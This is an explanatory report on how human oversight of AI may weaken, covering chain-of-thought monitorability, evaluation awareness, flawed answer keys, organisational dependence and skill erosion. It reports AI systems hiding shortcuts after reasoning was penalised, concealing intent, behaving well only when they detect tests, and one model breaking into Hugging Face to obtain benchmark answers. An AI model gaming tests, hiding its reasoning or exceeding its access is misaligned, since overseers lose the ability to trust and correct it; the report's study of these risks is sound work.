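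An automated check could also give people more time for the requests that matter. Suppose the shop's agent makes 300 requests a day. If the engineer spends ten seconds on each, that takes 50 minutes. If software settles 290 of them, the engineer can spend five minutes on each of the other ten in the same total time. But the engineer will never see a dangerous action that the software mistakes for a routine one. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

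## Can people still tell what an AI system did and why?

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer can't oversee an AI system without finding out what it did. Suppose an online shop's AI agent has changed how the site retries payments, and forty customers have paid twice. The shop's engineer wants to know whether the agent misunderstood the payment system, or saw that customers could be charged twice and ignored the risk because the tests passed. A misunderstanding calls for clearer instructions, while a deliberate shortcut might be a reason to stop using the agent.

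Four things could keep the engineer from finding out:

- The agent's decisions come from internal computation that nobody can fully read.
- The agent wrote down its reasoning, but the text may leave out what drove the decision.
- The records may be too long, or pile up too fast, for anyone to inspect.
- The company that built the agent may withhold information, such as how it trained the agent or which faults it already knew about.

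The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A system can become less monitorable for any of four reasons, which need different remedies.

### Why written reasoning gives a partial view

AI agents run on large language models, which do billions of calculations for every word they produce. A developer can record every number involved, but nobody can yet say in general what the numbers mean. So even with a complete record, the engineer couldn't tell why the agent treated its change as finished.

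Most leading models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The shop's agent might write that the bank sometimes replies late, that a retry could then charge the customer again, and that no test covers this. Anyone who read that would know about the fault before the change went live.

About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) why the reasoning a model writes out is useful to overseers. Their main argument is that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers of calculation for each word, so it has to use the text to carry out a long series of steps that depend on one another, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Models also tend to write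 out their reasoning when they don't need to, but training could change that.

The text can still mislead. A model might write harmless steps and leave out the incriminating ones, or give a reason it made up after reaching an answer. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a file, need hardly any reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A clear account that omits a crucial step would score high on legibility but low on coverage.

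An agent's written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a problem than of safety. The engineer learns something important if the agent writes that it will ignore the double charge, but much less if it writes nothing suspicious. Korbak and colleagues warn against treating a clean chain of thought as strong evidence of safety.

They also describe four ways in which developers could lose this view:

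1. Developers might do much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If only the result counts, nothing keeps the reasoning readable.
2. They might train the reasoning text itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive.
3. They might train only the final answers to look good, and change the reasoning as a side effect because the same parts of the model produce both.
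4. They might adopt new designs that let a model do long reasoning internally, without words.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to do each of these, such as better answers or lower running costs.

### Google's accidental experiment

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

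The training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during training. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

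As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the total rose by 26 per cent to 1,260 and 36.4 per cent of those were silent, silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled to about 459. An overseer who counted only how often the model talked about shortcuts would have seen a fall of more than half and might have concluded that the training was working.

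This is one small run with one comparison, but OpenAI had found a similar effect in *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 study. According to thezvi's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, reading the models' reasoning caught misbehaviour far more accurately than watching only their actions. When the researchers put direct training pressure on the reasoning, the models quickly learned to hide their intent and kept misbehaving.

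Neither result depends on a jump in ability. In Google's case, the comparison run suggests the penalty caused the change. A developer could make a near-human system harder to oversee in the same way while believing it was making the system safer. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. They then rewarded the model when its output was easier to predict from the reasoning behind it than from the reasoning in its other attempts at the same task. After this training, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the cheating, still well under half, while false alarms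 rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent.

### Solving problems without writing anything down

If models can do harder work without writing out their reasoning, the main argument for relying on written reasoning gets weaker. AISI has measured this in new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

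凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at contest mathematics may not carry over to planning something harmful. Still, many of the shortcuts that worry overseers probably take less than 40 minutes' thought.

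Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that they had little of this control. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so its tests don't show how often they do this in ordinary use. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had very strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

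OpenAI expects the trend to continue, with more intelligent models being harder to monitor through what they write. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes models' ability to work without written reasoning to better basic training and some design changes. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI bases its prediction on these two abilities, though it calls them imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

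*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) suggests that the first of these links is particularly hard to avoid. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and developers try to lower it because doing so improves almost everything else. The post collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working through problems without writing out the steps. If so, developers will lose some visibility into how models reason just by building better models in the usual way.

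### Reading the model directly

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal activity without relying on what it writes. One common tool is a probe, a simple program trained to tell honest examples from deceptive ones using the model's internal numbers, which researchers record while it handles many examples of each. They can then run the probe on new cases and flag any that resemble the deceptive examples. Other tools translate internal activity into words.

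These tools can find things that the written reasoning leaves out. According to akulakov, a Substack writer, Anthropic used them on its model Claude Mythos Preview and described one case in the system card (the safety document published with a model) in April 2026. The internal activity included thoughts about what an automated grader probably checked, but the written reasoning didn't, so an overseer who had only the text would have missed them.

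That is real progress, so it is too strong to say that nobody can see inside AI models. But finding one hidden thought doesn't show that there were no others. A probe can look only for what its makers trained it to find, and a translation into words may be wrong. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it became a reliable, practical way to oversee agents. The Mythos case shows that interpretability can already help specialists who have full access to a model, but the engineer at the shop doesn't have that access.

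### More records than anyone can read

A system can also be opaque because it produces too much to read. Suppose each of the agent's forty daily changes comes with 30,000 words of honest, readable reasoning. At 250 words a minute, the engineer would need two hours to read the reasoning for one change and 80 hours to read a full day's worth. The engineer could look up any single decision but couldn't know in advance which ones to check.

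After an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test, one researcher who analysed the incident concluded that agents generate too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on human review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs to review in a given period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the total reviewer time available in that period. If the load (*V* × *L*) grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives only 2.6 more years before the load exceeds *C*. Slowing the load's growth helps much more.

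Naito hasn't fitted his theoretical model to real institutions, but he cites signs of the pressure it describes. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited authors to two submissions a month. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites older evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid on average. That evidence comes from people reviewing human work, so AI's only role in this explanation is to increase the volume.

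### Information that developers withhold

Outsiders depend on developers for facts they can't learn by testing a model, such as what data it was trained on and which problems its developers found. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. This seemed to break promises Google had made to governments, including one at an international summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that the model had been tested before release. That may well be true, but outside overseers can't use test results that haven't been published.

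Developers also leave gaps in what they publish about their own oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes an analysis of the public record on AI agents inside AI companies. The analysis found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit finished, but no named role that could withdraw the approval. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone inside the company has that power.

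Secrecy is sometimes defensible. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research because the evidence could have helped competitors go faster, and publishing the details of a security flaw can help criminals. More disclosure can also backfire. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing users a model's chain of thought, because companies might then train the reasoning to look respectable, which would make it less informative. Giving independent evaluators private access would avoid some of these problems.

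### Why test results are weaker evidence

People can test what a system does even when they can't see how it works, but tests are also becoming less informative, mostly for reasons other than secrecy.

Some tests have become too easy. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked theoretical physicists for 50 unpublished research problems, most of which an expert in the right specialty could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent of the final answers right, for an average of under $3 a problem. A model that gets 49 of the 50 right can improve by only one more problem on this test, however much better it becomes. A test this easy also can't show where a system's limits are. METR's earlier time-horizon test had similar limitations.

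Models can also often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Evaluators would then see misbehaviour in 0.2 per cent of tests and underestimate the problem tenfold. Running more tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise without correcting the error. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, expects test recognition to become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

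The third problem is that the model may be more reliable than the answer key. In the physics study, several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two problems that didn't make necessary conventions clear. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so the key wasn't fully independent of AI. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

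Other physicists found the same thing on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six widely used tests by faculty and graduate researchers. On three tests drawn from public sources, they reviewed 152 model answers that had been marked wrong. In 148 of these cases, the fault lay with the question, the reference answer or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was the same quantity written as √6*P*/18.

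OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of expert-written questions rose from 47 to 79 per cent after corrections, although only 116 of the original 202 questions remained. For four of the six tests, the auditors checked only questions where every attempt had been marked wrong. They would have missed wrong answers marked right, so the corrected scores could be somewhat too high. The team had enough people and expertise to audit only 56 of the 70 problems on another test.

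A fixed number of mistakes in an answer key matters more as models improve. If a key has 50 mistakes in 1,000 questions and a model gets 400 questions wrong, about one in nine of the model's apparent errors will really be mistakes in the key. If a better model gets only 20 wrong, about 70 per cent of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. People's capacity to oversee the models therefore declines relative to what the models can do.

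Experts can still settle such disputes when a solution takes a day to work through. These studies don't show that people have lost the ability to judge AI's physics. But a regulator without a team of physicists could easily trust a faulty answer key and conclude that a model was much less capable than it is.

### What is easier to inspect in AI than in people

People already rely on experts whose minds they can't read, and in some ways overseers can get better evidence about an AI system than about a human expert. A surgeon's account of why an operation went wrong may be incomplete or self-serving, and no hospital can replay the operation with the same surgeon in the same state of mind.

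An organisation can log everything an agent does, copy the agent and run it again. If the engineer at the shop suspected that the agent mishandled late replies from the bank in 1 per cent of cases, 300 trials would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Korbak and colleagues suggest editing a model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, which would help show whether the reasoning affected the answer.

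Chandra and colleagues gave the same agents the same problems with and without internet access, and neither run could influence the other. This would be impossible with a human physicist, who would remember the problems the second time. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 98 per cent with internet access to 92 per cent without it, which suggests that the model had already learned much of the relevant literature.

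These advantages depend on access to the agent and a realistic rerun. The shop can't rerun the old agent if its maker has replaced that version, and a rerun is misleading if the agent recognises it as a test. The shop also has to recreate the original situation, including the exact moment when the bank was slow. Even so, an investigator with a copy of the model, full logs and enough time may learn more about one decision than they could from a person, so AI isn't more opaque than human experts in every respect.

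### Which kinds of opacity grow with ability?

People could become less able to tell what AI systems did and why even if AI stopped becoming more capable tomorrow. Models would not get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, or at recognising when they are being tested, and physicists could gradually correct their answer keys. But companies could still publish less, penalise models for what they write, or run ten times as many copies of the agents they already have.

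If ability kept rising and every developer made the most transparent choices available, outsiders would get the model cards and audit records they lack today, and developers would protect written reasoning from the kind of penalty Google applied by accident. But models would probably still do more of their work without writing it down, and there would be fewer questions that experts could answer better than the model. Interpretability might improve fast enough to compensate, but we have little evidence on this yet.

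Developers withhold information almost entirely by choice, though more powerful systems give them stronger reasons for secrecy. The volume of AI output depends more on cost and demand than on ability, and an organisation can limit that volume by accepting less of it. Models' internal computation is hard to read at any level of ability, but this becomes a bigger problem as they do more without writing it down. The reliability of what they do write depends on both their ability and people's choices.

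Keeping a model's reasoning visible can be fairly cheap. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to reason more briefly, which saves money because developers pay for every word a model produces. On a set of hard science questions, an AI judge's rating of the reasoning's readability and completeness fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56 per cent of that loss and gave up about a fifth of the savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24 per cent and gave up more than a quarter. The method can improve only the reasoning that a model writes down, so it would not help people follow how GPT-6 Astra solves problems without writing.

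## Why might organisations and governments be unable to stop using AI they cannot check?

Suppose the engineer at the online shop proves that the AI agent mishandles payments and asks the managers to switch it off. The managers accept the evidence but keep the agent. Oversight fails here only because the shop could not run without the agent.

An organisation depends on an AI system to the extent that stopping would harm it. Almost any organisation could stop using almost any system if it were willing to shrink, spend more or disappoint its customers enough. The harm from stopping can grow for years without anyone noticing, because nobody experiences it until they try to stop.

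### How switching off becomes expensive

Suppose the shop begins with ten engineers who each make two code changes a day, twenty in all. Just after adopting the agent, the shop could easily drop it, since all ten engineers are still there and know the work. Then four of them leave and the shop doesn't replace them. Without the agent, the other six could make only twelve changes a day, so returning to twenty would mean recruiting four people and waiting while they learned the code.

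Meanwhile the shop changes its tests, release schedule and complaints system to suit the agent's output, and stops updating the old checklists. New engineers couldn't work the old way until someone had reconstructed it.

Output also grows. Code now costs little to produce, so the shop opens in a dozen more countries, each with its own taxes and payment methods, and the agent makes a hundred changes a day. The shop has six engineers and would need fifty to do this work without the agent.

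Competition makes it even harder to stop using AI agents. A shop that paid fifty engineers instead would have to charge more than rivals that kept their agents. Kulveit and colleagues worry about ordinary incentives like this one. An order that applied to every shop at once would remove this obstacle, but not the others.

The more it costs to switch off the agent, the worse the faults the managers will tolerate. Suppose they plan two years ahead, and faults cost the shop £50,000 a month in refunds, or £1.2 million over that time. If switching off costs £100,000, they will do it. If it costs £4 million, they will keep the agent until the faults cost more than about £167,000 a month. They also have little reason to count losses that fall on other people, such as the overdraft fees of a customer who paid twice.

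Instead of switching the agent off, the managers could bar it from the payment code or go back to an earlier version. These options are much less disruptive, but they work only if someone can tell where the fault is, which is harder with an opaque system.

### An accounting firm that removed its software

The accountants in Lenharo's report, who forgot how to do routine tasks after years of automation, worked for a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case in detail, drawing on 25 interviews with 16 people. The accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value each year. National rules require this depreciation to be calculated differently for company accounts and for tax, and a mismatch can build up over several years and become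 very hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm bought a program that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. It worked so well that queries from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. The program provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. They submitted the reports without checking them, even though they were legally responsible for them. The firm sent one employee to outside training to keep up with the rules and pass them on. It only encouraged the others to go, and it never tested what they knew.

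In 2015, after seven years (more than a decade, according to Lenharo's report), managers decided to remove the program. They had found no fault in it and only wanted more uniform IT systems. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The one employee with the outside training disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about figures that didn't match. The old program had been allocating the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, and the accountants hadn't known this needed to be done. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors and produce correct reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

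The accountants then relearned the work. They studied old client records and the manual, tried to work out the program's logic from the spreadsheets it could export, and attended training that was now compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

So the firm was able to stop and survived, but its dependence led to a painful couple of years. Its managers learned how much harm that dependence would do only by living through it. If they had asked beforehand how things were going, they would have heard that everything was fine. Recovery also relied on people outside the firm who still understood the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that lost skill gives a supplier more bargaining power, and this firm had to ask for help from a supplier it had just dropped.

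This evidence comes from one firm and one task, and mostly from people's memories. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. The case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also warn that a firm that avoids automation altogether may fall behind its competitors.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office often blamed the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, and demanded repayment or prosecuted them.

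The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The report said that about 1,000 people had been convicted on the basis of Horizon data, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that its data were always accurate.

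Horizon recorded almost everything that branches sold or paid out, so they couldn't trade without it. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version had not been "remotely robust". The Post Office planned to replace the system, but the inquiry heard in 2024 that the replacement was years late and far over budget. In a survey for the inquiry that year, more than half of the subpostmasters who answered reported unexplained discrepancies in the previous twelve months. The Post Office was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025.

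The Post Office also had a reason to defend Horizon that the accounting firm never had with its program. Each conviction depended on the claim that Horizon was reliable, so admitting a serious fault would have called all of them into question. The more decisions an organisation makes using a system, the more it would have to reconsider if it admitted such a fault. A benefits agency that had used AI to decide two million claims a year for five years would have ten million decisions to reopen. At half an hour each, that would take five million hours, or about 3,000 people working for a year.

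Horizon and the accounting program were much simpler than current AI. They followed rules that programmers had written, so an expert with the code and the records could in principle trace an error to its source. That is often impossible with a large language model. But the two systems were hard to withdraw because people had lost knowledge, procedures had been rebuilt around the software, and past decisions had relied on it. Those difficulties do not depend on how the software works.

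Modern AI could reduce some of these difficulties. It can help staff understand an old system or write a new one, and a company can often give one model's instructions to another with few changes. But a single AI model may do hundreds of different jobs in an organisation, whereas the accounting program did one, so removing the model could cause the accountants' problem in every department at once.

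### Fewer beginners

An organisation that wants to go back to human work, or just to check AI properly, has to find people who know how. Most experts start as juniors, and there are signs that employers are hiring fewer juniors for the kinds of work that AI can do.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed US payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI (roughly, how much of the work AI could do). Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in this age group was therefore about 19 per cent lower in the most exposed occupations than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

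Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the data show no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

Whether AI caused this is disputed. Interest rates rose steeply in the same period, and firms often hire less when borrowing is expensive. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), an earlier note by the same researchers, argued that interest rates are not a good explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

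Other findings weaken the case that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for occupations' education requirements, and it is larger in their sample of firms than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the figures as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect. AI is probably part of the cause, since the difference between occupations where it automates work and those where it assists workers is hard to explain otherwise, but nobody knows how large a part.

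Hiring fewer beginners would reduce the supply of experts slowly. Suppose a profession takes in 19 per cent fewer beginners every year from now on, people become senior after ten years, and they then work for another thirty. The number of senior people stays the same for the first ten years. After twenty years, a third of them come from the smaller intakes, so there are about 6 per cent fewer in total. That alone wouldn't leave a country without experts, but it would matter more if the amount of AI work to check grew a great deal over those twenty years, or if hiring in some fields almost stopped. A profession that hired no beginners in 2026 would have no one newly ready for promotion in 2036, whatever salary it offered, because the experience takes ten years to gain.

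### Early-career mathematicians

People may also choose to leave a field even if there are jobs in it. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff asked 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions whether their chance of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the previous couple of months, when AI solved several famous problems.

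Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9 per cent of the young mathematicians surveyed said they had become less likely to stay in their career. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that about 9 per cent had become more likely to stay. Of those who answered a question about jobs, 76.3 per cent expected AI to make a tenure-track post harder to get, and 6.9 per cent expected AI to make one easier to get.

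These people volunteered to answer, and those most upset about AI may have been the most likely to volunteer. The main question also measures a change in expectations, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 95 to 90 per cent counts the same as someone who has given up. The survey doesn't show how many will leave.

Senior mathematicians have used the term "proof digestion" for turning AI's proofs into explanations that people can follow. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report on an MIT mathematics department survey, says more than half of respondents would leave the profession if that were the only work left. Some junior researchers said professors were already sending them AI-generated proofs to check.

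The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November runs to about 17 million lines of code. Computers have confirmed that it is correct, but mathematicians had only begun to write a version that people could read when DeepTech reported on it. Universities may not want to pay for such work. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year it costs to employ a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of AI credits for a professor.

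Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of the mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), are more hopeful. In *Mathematics of the Future*, they expect AI to change the profession rather than end it. They want universities to hire people for their understanding and judgement, and to assess this through talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring as well as published papers. That would help to keep people in the profession who can judge AI's mathematics. But going by the survey, the jobs would need to offer more than explaining what a machine had done.

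AI companies are helping to pay for some of the checking of AI-assisted research. In October the Simons Foundation, which funds scientific research, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic that will support this work, among other things. The foundation decides who gets the money, which gives researchers some independence. One academic quoted by DeepTech said the sum would cover only a few dozen two-year research posts.

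### Regulators that rely on developers

Governments both use and regulate AI. As users, they face the same difficulties as the shop but have fewer alternatives. A shop can close its foreign sites, but a tax office can't stop collecting tax while it rebuilds its procedures. A regulator that ordered a widely used model offline might also shut down part of its own government.

A regulator can use its powers sensibly only if it has people who can judge what developers tell it, and those people are expensive. In 2025, the US government's main civil-service pay scale stopped at $195,200 a year, while leading AI companies were advertising research jobs at more than $300,000, often plus shares. Some governments pay more for these skills. The UK's AISI has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, far above ordinary civil-service pay. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in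 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that the AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because few other places train people to build the most advanced models. Hiring from industry can help oversight, since a former developer may know which test results a company would rather not disclose. The risk to oversight is greater if the regulator's staff expect to return to the industry, or if they can't check a company's claim without asking that company.

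Regulators also rely on developers for evidence. Outside evaluators can test a model before release only if its developer gives them access. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, relied on the company's own data and staff. Evaluators with no legal right to access might hesitate to publish a harsh report because the developer could refuse to cooperate next time.

Regulators in other industries have the same problem and often manage it. Drug companies run most of the trials of their own medicines, but they can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the results. But the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency then grounded the model for 20 months, which it could do partly because airlines had other aircraft to fly.

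Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments could permanently lose the ability to take decisions back from AI. In this account, each visible crisis draws money and analysts away from long-term work, until rebuilding the lost expertise costs more than any government will pay. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures reflect the model's assumptions and use no data from real governments. Emergencies plausibly pull staff away from prevention, but the simulation can't show that governments would never hire them back.

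### Dependence that people already manage

Modern societies can't stop using electricity either, but few people think they have lost control as a result. Hospitals keep generators, banks keep spare data centres, and companies negotiate contracts that let them change suppliers. The shop could similarly send a small share of its changes to a second company's agent, keep enough engineers to run payments by hand, and switch its main agent off for a day every few months to see what breaks, a test that would have taught the accounting firm a lot in 2012.

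This reply is strong where people can easily tell that something has gone wrong. When the power fails, the lights go out, and a cheap meter shows whether the voltage is right. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, but everyone could see which machines had failed, and technicians soon knew which file to delete.

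Spare suppliers and backup plans protect an organisation much better against AI that breaks down than against AI that it can't check. A backup generator can start as soon as the power fails, but a fallback for AI that gives wrong answers is used only once somebody notices the errors. Post Office branches could still open and serve customers throughout the years when Horizon, their accounting system, was producing false shortfalls.

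Changing supplier also doesn't help if the new supplier's system has the same fault. Competing models learn from much of the same text, and many products that look different run on the same few models. Suppose three suppliers' systems each get 1 per cent of decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same decision once in a million, but if half of each system's errors come from a shared fault, this will happen about once in 200 decisions. A customer who switched from one system to another would still face half of the old errors, and might take matching answers from the two systems as proof that both were right.

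Organisations may also rely on the same fallbacks. The accounting firm could call in consultants because few other firms needed them that month. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI agent, and each plans to hire ten contractors if it has to switch the agent off. If the country has 3,000 suitable contractors, only 300 companies can carry out their plans at once. A regulator that inspected the plans one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them.

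## Do lost skill, dependence and opacity make one another worse?

A company that can't manage without its AI system gives its staff few chances to work without it. The staff get out of practice, and the company becomes even less able to manage without the system. If the system is also opaque, checking it takes more skill, and the staff now have less. These effects could reinforce one another until oversight fails, or they could level off long before then.

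Most research on this question consists of mathematical models. These can show what would follow if their assumptions were true, but they don't measure what happens in practice.

### What a check costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start with the cost of checking one piece of work:

c_H = w × t_fb ÷ S

Here c_H is the verification cost, w is the expert's wage, and S is the skill the expert has built up through experience. The feedback delay, t_fb, is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. More skill lowers the verification cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

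The formula multiplies the wage by the whole delay because the expert is responsible for the result until the outcome is known. That makes sense for the investor, but it overstates the cost for an engineer who spends twelve minutes on a code change and moves on. For this kind of work, it makes more sense to treat t_fb as the time a check takes.

Opacity increases the time a check takes (t_fb) and deskilling reduces the reviewer's skill (S), so their effects on the cost of a check multiply. A check that costs £100 would cost £200 if opacity doubled the time it took, and the same if the reviewer's skill halved. If both happened, it would cost £400. Lost skill and opacity can therefore make each other more damaging even if neither causes the other.

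An organisation will pay for a check only if it costs less than some limit. Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. This figure can greatly understate the problem. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task. AI can do 60 of them more cheaply and people can afford to check 50, but only 30 are on both lists. The gap is 10 percentage points, yet AI could be doing 30 kinds of task that nobody can afford to check.

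Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from these unchecked tasks. They expect companies to use AI for many of them anyway, because a company keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

### How practice maintains skill

In the same model, skill changes over time according to this equation:

dS/dt = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1 − γ) − d × S

- dS/dt is the speed at which skill is changing.
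- δ is how efficiently people turn study and practice into skill.
- T_e is the time they spend on formal education.
- T_m is the time they spend on measurable work, the kind that AI can take over. This work is also their practice.
- T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of it teaches compared with an hour of real work.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much study matters compared with practice.
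- d is the rate at which skill fades.

People gain skill by combining study with practice, and each year they lose a fixed proportion of it. The equation multiplies study by practice, so someone who never practises gains no skill, however much they study.

This illustration uses invented values of δ = 1, T_e = 1, γ = 0.5 and d = 0.1 a year, with no simulated practice. In the model, all of a person's time adds up to 1, so T_e and T_m are given here as index numbers relative to their starting levels. If T_m is 1, people gain one unit of skill a year. At a skill level of 10 they also lose one unit a year, so skill stays at 10.

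Now suppose AI takes over three-quarters of their practice, and T_m falls to 0.25. The yearly gain drops to √0.25, or 0.5. Skill then falls until the yearly loss is also 0.5, which happens at a level of 5.

| Years after AI takes over the work | Skill | Cost of a check at a constant wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | £100 |
| 1 | 9.5 | £105 |
| 5 | 8.0 | £124 |
| 10 | 6.8 | £146 |
| 20 | 5.7 | £176 |
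| Long run | 5 | £200 |

Skill keeps falling for decades because of the work AI took over in that first step, even if AI never improves again. If the assumptions hold, AI could stay at today's level and people would still get worse at overseeing it.

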